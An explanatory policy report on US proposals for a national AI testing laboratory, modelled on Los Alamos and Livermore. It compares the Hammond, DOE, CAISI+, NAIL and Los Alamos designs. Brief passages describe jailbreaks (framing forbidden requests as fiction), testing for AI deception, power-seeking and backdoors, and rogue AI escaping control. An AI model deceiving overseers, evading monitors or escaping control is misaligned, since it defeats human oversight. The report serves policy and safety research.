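# Proposals for a US National Laboratory for AI

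## What is a national laboratory, and what do Los Alamos and Livermore do?

Several US proposals would create a government-sponsored laboratory for artificial intelligence (AI), or assign the work to the existing nuclear weapons laboratories, so that federal scientists and AI companies could study and test the most capable AI models together. The usual templates are Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. At both, the government owns the site and sets the mission, and a contractor runs the laboratory.

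Los Alamos and Livermore are two of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. All but one of the 17 are also federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. An FFRDC is a body that an outside organization runs under a long-term contract to meet a federal agency's research need. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for Congress, counts 41 of them under 12 agencies, working on subjects that include cybersecurity, cancer and astronomy. In fiscal 2024 they carried out 17 percent of all federally funded research and development, worth more than $31 billion. A new FFRDC for AI would therefore have a fairly ordinary organizational form.

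### How the arrangement works

Each federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) has a sponsor, the federal agency that funds it. To create one under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, the sponsor must show that neither its own staff nor private companies could meet the need as well. It must also employ people who know enough to judge the center's work. It then defines the mission, picks an operator and signs a contract for up to five years. After a review, it can renew the contract for up to five more years at a time. Most of the money comes through the sponsor's budget, which Congress approves each year.

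The operator hires and manages the staff, maintains the buildings and decides how to carry out the research. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has proposed an AI laboratory under the Department of Commerce. Its paper, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, cites an expert panel's view that the best sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. Sponsors do not always keep to that division, and the paper also mentions complaints that the Department of Energy drifted into micromanagement after earlier worries about management led it to tighten its oversight.

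Because the staff work for the contractor, federal limits on pay and hiring mostly do not apply to them. AI proposals rely on this feature more than on any other. It dates from the Second World War, when, according to Gallo, officials widely believed that government was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists. People in Washington believe much the same today. Under this arrangement, very few of the people involved are civil servants. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and a third weapons laboratory, Sandia, had 1,755 federal employees in early 2026, according to a count by congressional auditors reported in Defense Daily's *GAO*. Los Alamos and Livermore alone employ well over 20,000 people.

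An FFRDC also has access to data that ordinary contractors do not, including sensitive government data and private suppliers' proprietary data. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to its sponsor, and it may not use what it learns to compete with private companies for federal research contracts. Those conditions would matter a good deal to AI companies, because their most valuable property is secret.

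A second label, "government-owned, contractor-operated" (GOCO), means that the federal government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a contractor supplies the staff and management. Both labels apply to Los Alamos and Livermore, but an FFRDC need not be a GOCO site. It can work out of offices that belong to its operator, so a proposal for an AI FFRDC need not involve a federal campus.

A company made up of several partners operates each laboratory. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists Triad National Security as the operator of Los Alamos, with the research organization Battelle Memorial Institute, Texas A&M University and the University of California as members. Lawrence Livermore National Security operates Livermore, and its partners are the University of California and three engineering and nuclear firms: Bechtel National, Babcock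 & Wilcox and Amentum.

The government keeps control over these companies in two ways. One is an annual performance grade. NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) grades Livermore's operator against goals the agency set in advance, and the grade determines the operator's fee. *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by the local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs, reports that the operator earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million for fiscal 2025. The fee is small compared with the laboratory's budget, which is in the billions, but it is the part the company stands to lose.

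The government can also replace the contractor. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for most of the laboratory's history, until a partnership that included the university and Bechtel won the contract in 2006. NNSA ended that contract early after a series of safety and management failures, Exchange Monitor reported, and Triad took over in November 2018. The site, equipment and mission stayed the same. Such changes are not the norm, though. NNSA extended the Livermore contract to September 2031 without competition, according to the University of California, and another Energy Department laboratory, Pacific Northwest, has operated under the same contract since 1964. Gallo lists noncompetitive awards among the standing concerns in Congress about FFRDCs, along with weak oversight and "mission creep", a center's gradual expansion into work outside its original purpose.

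### From the first bombs to weapons without tests

Los Alamos opened in 1943 as the design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program to build an atomic bomb, which some people now hold up as a model for AI. Its staff designed the device for the first nuclear test, in July 1945, and the two bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month. The Army Corps of Engineers had signed contracts with outside organizations to attract and keep the scientists it needed. Congress made this contracting method permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* explains.

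The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, among others, founded Livermore in 1952. They wanted a second weapons design laboratory to compete with Los Alamos, which they thought was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories produced rival warhead designs through the Cold War, and each still reviews the other's work.

In those decades, designers could settle an argument about a warhead by detonating one. The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test in 1992. Since then, both laboratories have had to vouch for the weapons without detonating them, through a program called stockpile stewardship.

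Technicians first take weapons out of the stockpile, dismantle them and look for corrosion, cracks and other effects of age. When they find a change, physicists run computer simulations of the explosion to work out whether the change matters. They check the simulation codes against records of the old explosive tests and against new experiments that each reproduce one part of the process. Los Alamos, for instance, takes X-ray pictures of metal parts while conventional explosives crush them.

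Livermore's National Ignition Facility is a building-sized instrument with 192 lasers. They fire up to 2.2 megajoules into a cylinder the size of a pencil eraser, and the energy squeezes a tiny capsule of hydrogen until the atoms fuse, as they do in a thermonuclear weapon. In December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and by 2025 the record had reached 8.6 megajoules. Livermore's scientists use the results to check their three-dimensional weapon codes and to study questions left unresolved by underground nuclear tests, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025).

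The last step is a judgment by the laboratory directors, who personally state whether each type of weapon remains safe and reliable, and whether any doubt is serious enough to need an explosive test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes this annual assessment of the active stockpile as part of its core responsibility. Separate panels of outside experts meet periodically to critique the quality of the research and the technical workforce, and they report to NNSA. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that the panels consistently affirmed the value of its research, though the reviewers include members of the operator's own board.

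The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists $1.21 billion for Livermore in the weapons research and engineering account for fiscal 2026. That includes $518 million for laser fusion and $238 million for advanced computing.

The end of testing may not be permanent. President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing in October 2025, but about a year later the administration had still not made clear whether that would include nuclear explosions (Türkiye Gazetesi, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi!*). The underground blast in Nevada that NNSA (2026) announced in September 2026 used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of small nuclear explosions. The experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) thought full tests would backfire, because other countries would also test and could gain knowledge the United States already has.

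This history is an appealing precedent for AI because government scientists give a considered verdict on a dangerous technology without trying it out for real, but the parallel is loose. Weapons physicists have equations they trust, decades of test records, and exact knowledge of what a warhead is supposed to do. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a large AI model will do in a new situation. However, AI testers can run the actual model as often as their budgets allow, which weapons designers can't do with a warhead. The institution, with its long-serving teams whose leaders sign a judgment every year, probably carries over to AI better than the methods do.

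### Staff and money today

| | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1943 | 1952 |
| Operator | Triad National Security | Lawrence Livermore National Security |
| Current contract ends | October 2028 | September 2031 |
| Staff | 14,150 or 16,487, depending on the count | 9,340 |
| Total budget, fiscal 2025 | $5.28 billion | $3.71 billion |
| Energy Department funds, fiscal 2026 | $5.13 billion | $2.65 billion |
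| Energy Department request, fiscal 2027 | $6.75 billion | $3.20 billion |

The last two rows come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) and leave out what other customers pay. The request is the president's proposal, which Congress may change.

Los Alamos publishes two staff figures that do not match, and it does not explain the difference. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab* gives a total workforce of about 14,150, including guards and contractors. The laboratory's *2025 Economic Impact on New Mexico* (2025) gives 16,487 employees, excluding contractors. The larger figure is based on payments over a whole fiscal year, so it probably includes summer students and people who left.

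Most of the money at both laboratories goes to weapons. Weapons account for $2.30 billion of Livermore's $2.65 billion from the Energy Department in fiscal 2026, about 87 percent. *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, puts their share of the Los Alamos request for 2027 at 86 percent. Other agencies also buy work from the laboratories. Livermore did $449 million of this work in fiscal 2025, equal to 13 percent of its operating costs, and the Department of Defense was by far the largest customer. An AI testing program of, say, $50 million a year would be a small part of either laboratory's work, which could spare it attention or leave it last in line for computers and staff.

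### Why AI policymakers look to them

The laboratories are attractive for AI work partly because they employ people with security clearances and classified knowledge. Testing whether an AI model reveals useful information about building a nuclear weapon requires someone who can recognize that information, and most people who can lawfully do so work at places like these. Their knowledge extends beyond warhead design. Livermore has $98 million in fiscal 2026 for work against nuclear terrorism and proliferation, and its list of facilities includes a center for select agents, the government's term for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

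Both laboratories also have supercomputers. Livermore's El Capitan, which ranked as the world's fastest in late 2025, can perform nearly three billion billion calculations a second (2.79 exaflops). Los Alamos has an AI-oriented machine called Venado, and Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reported plans for two more with the computer maker HPE and the chip company NVIDIA. The government bought machines of this class largely for weapons simulation, so they are not necessarily available to outsiders who want to test AI models.

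The sites are also hard to break into, physically and electronically. Los Alamos has a guard force of about 330. Livermore has $101 million for nuclear security in fiscal 2026 and another $84 million for information technology and cybersecurity. An AI company that lends out its best model would want some assurance that a foreign intelligence service will not steal it, and few civilian research institutions could offer as much assurance as these laboratories.

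Finally, the laboratories are stable enough for a scientist to spend a career on one problem. Their contracts may run for decades, and their mission has continued through every administration since Truman's. A small office inside a federal department lacks this protection when priorities change.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* is a two-minute pitch for "sustained investment", and it includes evaluation of AI's reliability, safety and security in the work it would fund. Most of the other items concern building AI for weapons design and science, using the laboratory's store of weapons test data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a similar focus. Staff there use AI to inspect 3D-printed parts and manage supercomputer jobs, and they lead ten projects in the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department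 program that applies AI to scientific research. The Federation of American Scientists argues that laboratories like Los Alamos aim their AI work at scientific discovery rather than the evaluation of frontier models, and gives this as a reason to found a new institution. That seems a fair description of what the two laboratories advertise, though it is less clear that it describes what they could do if a sponsor asked.

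### The language of AI testing

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from numbers set during training, when computers repeatedly adjust them to fit very large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A frontier model from two years ago may now be middling, so a laboratory that tests frontier models must keep testing new ones.

The learned numbers are the model weights, which are stored in a set of computer files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer's permission and retrain it to drop its safeguards. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights also avoids the enormous cost of training it. This is why guards and cybersecurity come up so often in the discussion.

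An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. Working virologists write 200 questions about problems that come up in lab work, leaving out any that a web search would answer. The testers put each question to the model several times, because its answers vary, and mark the answers against a key. They also give the questions to human specialists. If the specialists average 40 percent and the model 60 (invented figures), the testers have good reason to worry, though they have not yet shown that the model could guide a beginner through the work. To test that, they might give two groups of novices a harmless practice task, let one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. Such a trial takes months and costs far more than the written test.

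A model may also refuse to answer, which can hide an ability. In red-teaming, experts try to get a model to produce harmful output or behavior. One common method is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's guardrails, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. A red team that succeeds has found a real weakness, but failure shows only that those people could not do it in the time they had, so interpreting the result depends heavily on the team's skill and how long it had access.

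Pre-deployment testing is evaluation, including red-teaming, done before a developer releases a model. The timing matters because the developer can still change the model, add safeguards or decide not to release it. After release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still patch or withdraw it, but a company that has published the weights cannot recall the copies.

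## What kind of AI laboratory has been proposed, and by whom?

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposed that AI companies train and test their riskiest models inside government facilities. The main designs since then have come from the Energy Department's laboratories and the Federation of American Scientists. These designs differ on who should run the laboratory, and some are only partly about testing.

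### Hammond's project

Hammond made the case in an essay for Politico and at greater length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He proposed five functions for the project. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans to it in confidence and agree on common safety rules. With their help, the government would build data centers with no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"), so that a model could not escape onto the internet. Companies would have to do safety research together and bring dangerous models to these centers for training and testing. Academics would get access to the inner workings of large models. Finally, agencies would use the computers to train models on government data too sensitive to give to a vendor.

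Hammond sorted research into tiers, a system he borrowed from biological laboratories. Green work, which covered nearly every product then on the market, could continue without restrictions. Orange work involved models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. A company doing it would disclose its plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. Red work involved training runs so large that the government would allow them only in its own secure centers. Companies with clearance would do their own red work there under official supervision, and would also join a shared program to create and test the most powerful models yet. Hammond suggested using the amount of computing in a training run as a rough guide to its tier, and lowering the threshold whenever someone found a more efficient way to train.

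Despite the title, much of the plan is joint testing, and the companies would keep their products and most of their research. Hammond chose the name partly to distance himself from people who wanted to pause work on stronger models. He also wanted the government to build models, including some more powerful than any company could afford to make and some that researchers would deliberately train to misbehave.

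Hammond saw a gap that the market had failed to fill. Few researchers outside the companies could study a large model without restrictions, and fewer still had the computers to do it. The companies had little reason to fill the gap. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, but the explanations worked well for only about 1,000. Hammond doubted that any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that was easier to understand but performed worse.

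Hammond's plan depends on compulsion. He wrote that the government should compel company leaders to take part, and the disclosure rules for orange and red work would bind every AI company under US jurisdiction. He said much less about which law would allow this. He was also flexible about which agency would host the laboratory. It could be the Energy Department or a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which handles measurement and technical standards within the Commerce Department.

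### The Energy laboratories' pitch to Congress

That same summer, staff from the Energy Department's labs briefed Congress on a 200-page report of their own, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. Taylor (2023), in *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*, described a plan to follow the department's $1.8 billion supercomputer program with an AI initiative several times as large. The department itself had not taken an official position.

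The laboratories wanted to build AI for their own scientists. They proposed large general-purpose models trained for science and national security, which they thought would take a "moonshot" effort. They also proposed fast approximate models to replace slow physics simulations, AI that tunes particle accelerators as they run, and robots that make and test new materials. One suggestion was to use AI-generated designs as a starting point for new nuclear weapons systems. They saw a gap in American science. Other countries were catching up in supercomputing, the existing program was about to end, and an advisory committee feared that many of its staff would leave for private companies.

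Safety appears in the report mostly as an obstacle to using AI, because scientists cannot easily validate a model's output when they don't know how the model reached it. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the report's lead organizers, told Senate staff that the Department of Energy was "probably not the right organization" to lead on monitoring and regulation. This was a notable concession from someone asking for billions of dollars, and it is relevant to every later plan to put AI testing under the department.

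In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to spread frontier models and the computers to run them across all 17 Department of Energy national laboratories, according to Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024). The bill would also have required the department to run a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, ExecutiveGov reported. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* defines alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Congress did not pass the bill.

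The part of the idea that concerned using AI for science made more progress. In November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting the government's supercomputers, experiments and data in one AI platform. The Department of Energy has since picked 26 problems for the mission, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), and has set up a consortium open to companies and universities, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE launches Genesis consortium* (2026). The laboratories therefore got much of the program they had asked for in 2023. Because that program is for using AI in research, anyone who wants a laboratory for testing frontier models still has to make a separate case.

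### Two plans for the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department already has a center that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it founded inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. CAISI has agreements with five AI companies and has run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But it is small, with a budget in mid-2025 of about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's.

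A policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists proposed a much larger version that year, named "CAISI+". The proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, calls for a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year and 80 to 150 technical staff. The staff would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as deception or power-seeking, and research how to keep AI under control.

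They would also handle emergencies. By law, the center's director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks, and could put warnings into the President's daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior national security officials. That is a lot of access for the head of an office in a standards agency. The center would also report to Congress on risks every year. Of all the designs, this one is closest to the system at the weapons laboratories, where directors regularly sign a judgment about the stockpile.

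CAISI+ would not need many computers. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 of the best AI chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models, and xAI had a cluster of 200,000. Guarding the computers would be harder. Some tests require the center to keep a copy of the model's weights on its own machines, and others use secret information such as nuclear weapons designs, so a thief who broke in could steal both.

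The fellow therefore proposed an air-gapped core facility that meets "Security Level 5", a standard from the research organization RAND for computers that must withstand attack by a hostile state. This would take new research as well as construction, because Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, had concluded that neither existing data centers nor the AI companies' own sites were secure enough. In the meantime, CAISI+ would borrow classified computers from the Energy laboratories. According to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of the memo, it might need them permanently for some work because Commerce cannot originate computing jobs at the highest levels of secrecy. If the core facility is never built, the center could not safely hold model weights, which would severely limit its testing, according to the memo.

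Companies would still take part voluntarily. The plan would add agreements on access to models in an emergency, and would exempt companies' sensitive commercial data from freedom-of-information requests. The White House would then study whether the government needs stronger powers, such as subpoenas or a legal right to test a model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would instead make the review compulsory.

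The memo's target of full capacity by early 2027 now looks unachievable. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would authorize $100 million for CAISI, but it stalled before they introduced it, largely because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some lawmakers tried to add similar funding to a smaller bill in June 2026, but a procedural rule prevented it. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would write CAISI into law and set up a program of AI testbeds across several agencies.

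The Federation of American Scientists has also published a plan for a new laboratory under the Commerce Department, the National AI Laboratory (NAIL). A university or nonprofit would run it as an FFRDC, under CAISI's supervision. The proposal responds to the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. Nearly two-fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve Commerce, and the Federation doubts that the department can hire enough experts to carry them out, because AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most government salaries.

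NAIL would start by developing evaluations that predict how models perform in real use and allow fair comparisons between them, because a model can currently do well on a test and then perform poorly in the job it was bought for. International standards could then build on those methods. The laboratory would also look for security flaws in American and foreign models, including jailbreaks, hidden backdoors, and training data that an attacker has tampered with, and advise on which models and chips need export controls. Some staff would do long-term research while others tested new models on short deadlines, and much of this work would need no security clearance.

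Commerce is partly a trade department, so better tests and standards are meant to help American companies sell AI abroad as well as make it safer. NAIL would try to get companies to agree on how to check new models for security problems, much as NIST has done in other industries. It would have no power to demand a model, so it would have to persuade companies to cooperate. It would also have to persuade some of their researchers to take a pay cut in exchange for the freedom to choose their problems and publish the results.

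The Federation cites two laboratories as examples of success, neither of them a weapons laboratory. The California Institute of Technology runs the first, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for NASA. After the National Academies recommended in 2011 bringing samples back from Mars, NASA decided to send another rover, which the laboratory built and operated. The second, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and works for the Defense Department. The Federation also proposes a small pilot version of its AI laboratory, with dozens of staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

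### Los Alamos makes its own case

In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, published in November 2025, three Los Alamos researchers proposed an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the NNSA laboratories (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). They worry that another country will use AI to find a new weapon, or a way around American defenses, before the United States knows it is possible.

The Los Alamos researchers' argument is mostly about cost. It concerns problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some codes. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year for perhaps a million dollars. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, could produce and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. If that means $300, each attempt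 costs 30 cents and would be worth making even if it were three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea. An adversary can make the same calculation. The researchers conclude that the only way to find out what such a search might turn up is to run one on a very large scale.

The numbers are rough, and they apply only where a computer can check the answer. A new pathogen or missile still needs physical experiments, which agents do not make a thousand times cheaper. Even so, the factory would be a kind of evaluation that few others have proposed. It would put thousands of agents to work on real defense problems and see what they found, whereas a normal test asks a model a fixed set of questions. The laboratories would use the results to warn the government after a powerful new model arrives and before it spreads around the world.

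Generous and colleagues also want an air-gapped machine for studying "rogue" AI, meaning a system that acts outside human control, in realistic conditions. Hammond had suggested something similar two years earlier. Generous and colleagues add that governments should prepare teams and equipment in case such a system escapes, and should be more careful about what they publish. Models learn from public text, including discussions of how to catch a misbehaving model, and the researchers compare publishing such discussions to giving an enemy one's war plans.

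Companies have a different role here than in the Commerce plans, because Los Alamos mainly wants to use their models. The paper says a lack of computers and slow government purchasing keep the best models out of defense work. That has begun to change. Los Alamos has announced that OpenAI's models will run on its Venado supercomputer, which it is moving to a classified network where the three weapons laboratories will share it. Jason Pruet, a co-author of the paper who was then director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said in an interview with Dickman (2025), *Q&A with Jason Pruet*, that the companies are so far ahead and spend so much that working with them is "the only possible path".

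Pruet prefers to model the laboratory on the particle accelerators built after the Second World War. Physicists needed machines that no university could afford, so the Atomic Energy Commission paid for them, including the one at Stanford, and university scientists used them. He argues that AI research has reached a similar point. Venado, a machine at Los Alamos, has about 2,500 AI chips, while a typical university has 50 or 100, and Los Alamos already lets several universities use it. Such a laboratory would be a shared facility for outside researchers, much more like a telescope than a weapons program.

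The 2026 pitch from Los Alamos National Laboratory for a national AI initiative is less specific. Los Alamos would build "frontier-class" models on its weapons data and help detect nuclear, biological and cyber threats. Evaluating AI is only one item in a list of seven. Los Alamos names industry and universities as partners but gives no detail on what either side would contribute. The pitch seems to be a request for money to expand what Los Alamos already does, and a sponsor who wanted a testing laboratory would have to write that mission into the contract.

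| Design | Year | Host | Organization | Would it build models? | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's project | 2023 | Energy or NIST | New joint venture | Yes, beyond what companies could afford | Compulsory partners |
| Energy laboratories' program | 2023 | Energy | Existing laboratories | Yes, for science and security | Partners in the later Genesis consortium |
| CAISI+ | 2025 | Commerce | Enlarged office | No | Submit models voluntarily |
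| NAIL | After July 2025 | Commerce | New FFRDC | Small ones, for research | Help agree on test methods |
| AI Factory for Defense Science | 2025 | Energy (NNSA) | New unit in existing laboratories | Mostly runs existing models | Supply models |
| Los Alamos initiative | 2026 | Energy (NNSA) | Existing laboratory | Yes, partly on weapons data | Research partners |

### A new body or an existing laboratory?

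An existing laboratory could start sooner because it already has cleared staff, classified computers and guards, which a new organization would spend its first year or two acquiring. The weapons laboratories have also done some of this work. Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI planned an experiment to measure how much ChatGPT helps people carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for dangerous biological work. Livermore helped develop a testbed called Mjölnir, where power companies and others can upload an AI model, attack it and compare its weaknesses with those of other models, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

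These examples make NAIL harder to justify, because the sponsor of a new FFRDC must show that existing organizations cannot meet the need. Besides its point about Los Alamos, the Federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute works on defense and Commerce's own small FFRDC on cybersecurity. The Energy Department could reply that it would welcome the work.

Some members of Congress would prefer to use existing laboratories. In May 2025, Senators Jim Risch of Idaho and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico introduced the TEST AI Act to improve federal testing of AI. Risch praised Idaho National Laboratory as already a leader in AI and cybersecurity in *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025). Luján's state has Los Alamos and Sandia. Such local loyalty is an advantage for an existing laboratory because a senator will defend its budget every year.

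The best argument for a new body is that it could focus on AI. At Los Alamos or Livermore, an AI testing group would always compete with a much larger weapons program. Generous and two colleagues write that structural, cultural and policy barriers keep their laboratories working in old ways, and they want a dedicated AI organization "insulated from these pressures". This is the strongest testimony on the point, and a sponsor should take it seriously because all three know Los Alamos well.

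The proposed separate unit inside an existing laboratory's secure site seems better than either extreme. It would have the laboratory's clearances and secure rooms from the first day, and it could have its own budget and leadership. CAISI+ would achieve a similar result with a civilian center that borrows secure rooms from the laboratories. Either arrangement could fail if the host laboratory decides it needs its computers back.

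### Energy or Commerce?

The Department of Energy is the natural host for tests that involve secrets, since its laboratories already have cleared experts and secure rooms. They also have data that nobody else can get. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points to decades of archived scientific records and to supercomputers that can generate new data by simulation. Stevens told the Senate briefing that the department knew how to organize large teams from many fields. That is true, and Commerce has rarely had to do it.

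Testers mostly check whether a frontier model can write malicious software, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold. None of this involves nuclear secrets, so a civilian agency with a record of setting technical standards is better placed to do it than a weapons laboratory. Companies already send their models to CAISI, and foreign governments would probably accept a test method from NIST more readily than one from a weapons laboratory. The Institute for Progress calls CAISI the government's primary hub for understanding advanced AI, and argued in 2026 that it was well placed to help the country anticipate and prepare for new capabilities. The Institute noted that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. Congress could give CAISI a standing duty to prevent such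 delays.

Commerce has weaknesses too. Federal rules limit how it can hire and pay people, NIST's buildings are reportedly "crumbling", and CAISI has never had much money. Each department also has a stake in the results. Energy is a major user and builder of AI, so it would sometimes be evaluating its own tools and suppliers. Commerce wants American AI to sell abroad, and a bad test result could cost a company sales. Critics already see CAISI as too close to industry. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI describes itself as the companies' main point of contact in government, not as an independent evaluator.

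*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, by staff of that British think tank, takes the opposite view from Stevens on whether the people who study AI should also help to regulate it. It proposes a national laboratory called Sentinel that would test AI together with companies and become the "brain" of a future regulator. It argues that nobody yet knows how to control these systems, so a regulator without its own researchers would soon fall behind. The American plans mostly keep research and enforcement separate, although Hammond's project would have combined them.

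On balance, the case for having Commerce lead and Energy supply classified rooms and weapons expertise looks somewhat stronger, because most tests are unclassified. But this arrangement would require the two departments to cooperate for years, and the CAISI+ memo contains little about what happens when they disagree.

### Testing models, or building them too?

Testing models costs far less than building them. The Federation estimates that creating a model on the scale of industry's would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while researchers can experiment on existing models for a few million dollars a year in computing. A laboratory that only tests also has no model of its own to promote, and companies may feel safer lending their best work to an organization that will not compete with them.

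Hammond replies that testers who wait for companies to deliver a model will always be late. He argues that if the government builds models more advanced than the market will pay for, it can anticipate dangerous abilities and prepare for them. He also thinks some useful experiments, such as training a model to deceive people and studying how it does so, are too risky for a private company.

The argument that a national laboratory could stay ahead of the companies is weaker than it was in 2023. Hammond estimated that year that training GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million, and on that basis a few billion dollars of public money would have put a laboratory clearly ahead. By late 2025 Generous and colleagues were reporting that Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed a single computer costing $100 billion. No one proposing a laboratory today asks for close to that much, so early warning will have to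 come from testing the companies' unreleased models.

The case for building models that misbehave on purpose is stronger, because it does not require the largest models. Researchers can build a small model with a known flaw, or retrain an existing model to have one, and then check whether their tests detect the flaw. NAIL's plan allows for small models built from scratch, at much lower cost. Without such experiments, a laboratory would have trouble showing that its evaluations work.

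Los Alamos has a different reason to build an AI model. Its weapons test data are secret, so no company can simply take them and train a commercial product on them. If the government wants a model that understands warhead physics, cleared staff will have to train it on secure government machines, perhaps starting from a company's model. This is a good argument for a weapons-science program, and the laboratories can already make it through the Genesis Mission. But it has little bearing on whether the public can trust the next commercial model. A laboratory that did both weapons work and commercial model testing would need separate money for the testing, or the weapons work would probably use it up.

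## How does this differ from a Manhattan Project for AI?

A national laboratory would test AI, while a Manhattan Project for AI would be a much more ambitious national program to build the world's most powerful AI before China does. The United States could have either one without the other. People often confuse the two, and supporters of both like to mention Los Alamos.

### The commission and the energy secretary

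Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, made 32 recommendations in November 2024. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at all mental work.

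The commission suggested that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and the leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also suggested that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system for ranking defense orders. A chipmaker has to fill a DX order before its other customers' orders.

The commission gave no specific funding plan, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted. It also did not ask for a single laboratory, and the contracts it proposed were for multiple "companies". Read literally, the recommendation is for a very large purchasing program named after the Manhattan Project. Much of the later debate has been about a more extreme version, in which the government merges the companies' work into one project under its own control.

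In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. Later that week, he said "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. His speech there was mainly about building nuclear power plants to supply AI, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, which reported the remark.

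Wright seems to have meant the phrase as a call for urgency. On the same visit, he stopped by an event where scientists from nine national laboratories spent a day trying frontier models on their research problems and evaluating the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The event was much closer to joint testing than to a secret crash program. Almost two years later, private companies still build America's frontier models.

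### The two ideas compared

| | Manhattan-style project | Testing laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI before China | Find out what models can do and whether their safeguards work |
| Ownership | The government owns or directs the work | Companies own the models; the government funds the laboratory |
| Who builds frontier models? | The project, with companies as contractors or parts of it | The companies |
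| Secrecy | Most of the work | Company secrets, and tests that involve weapons |
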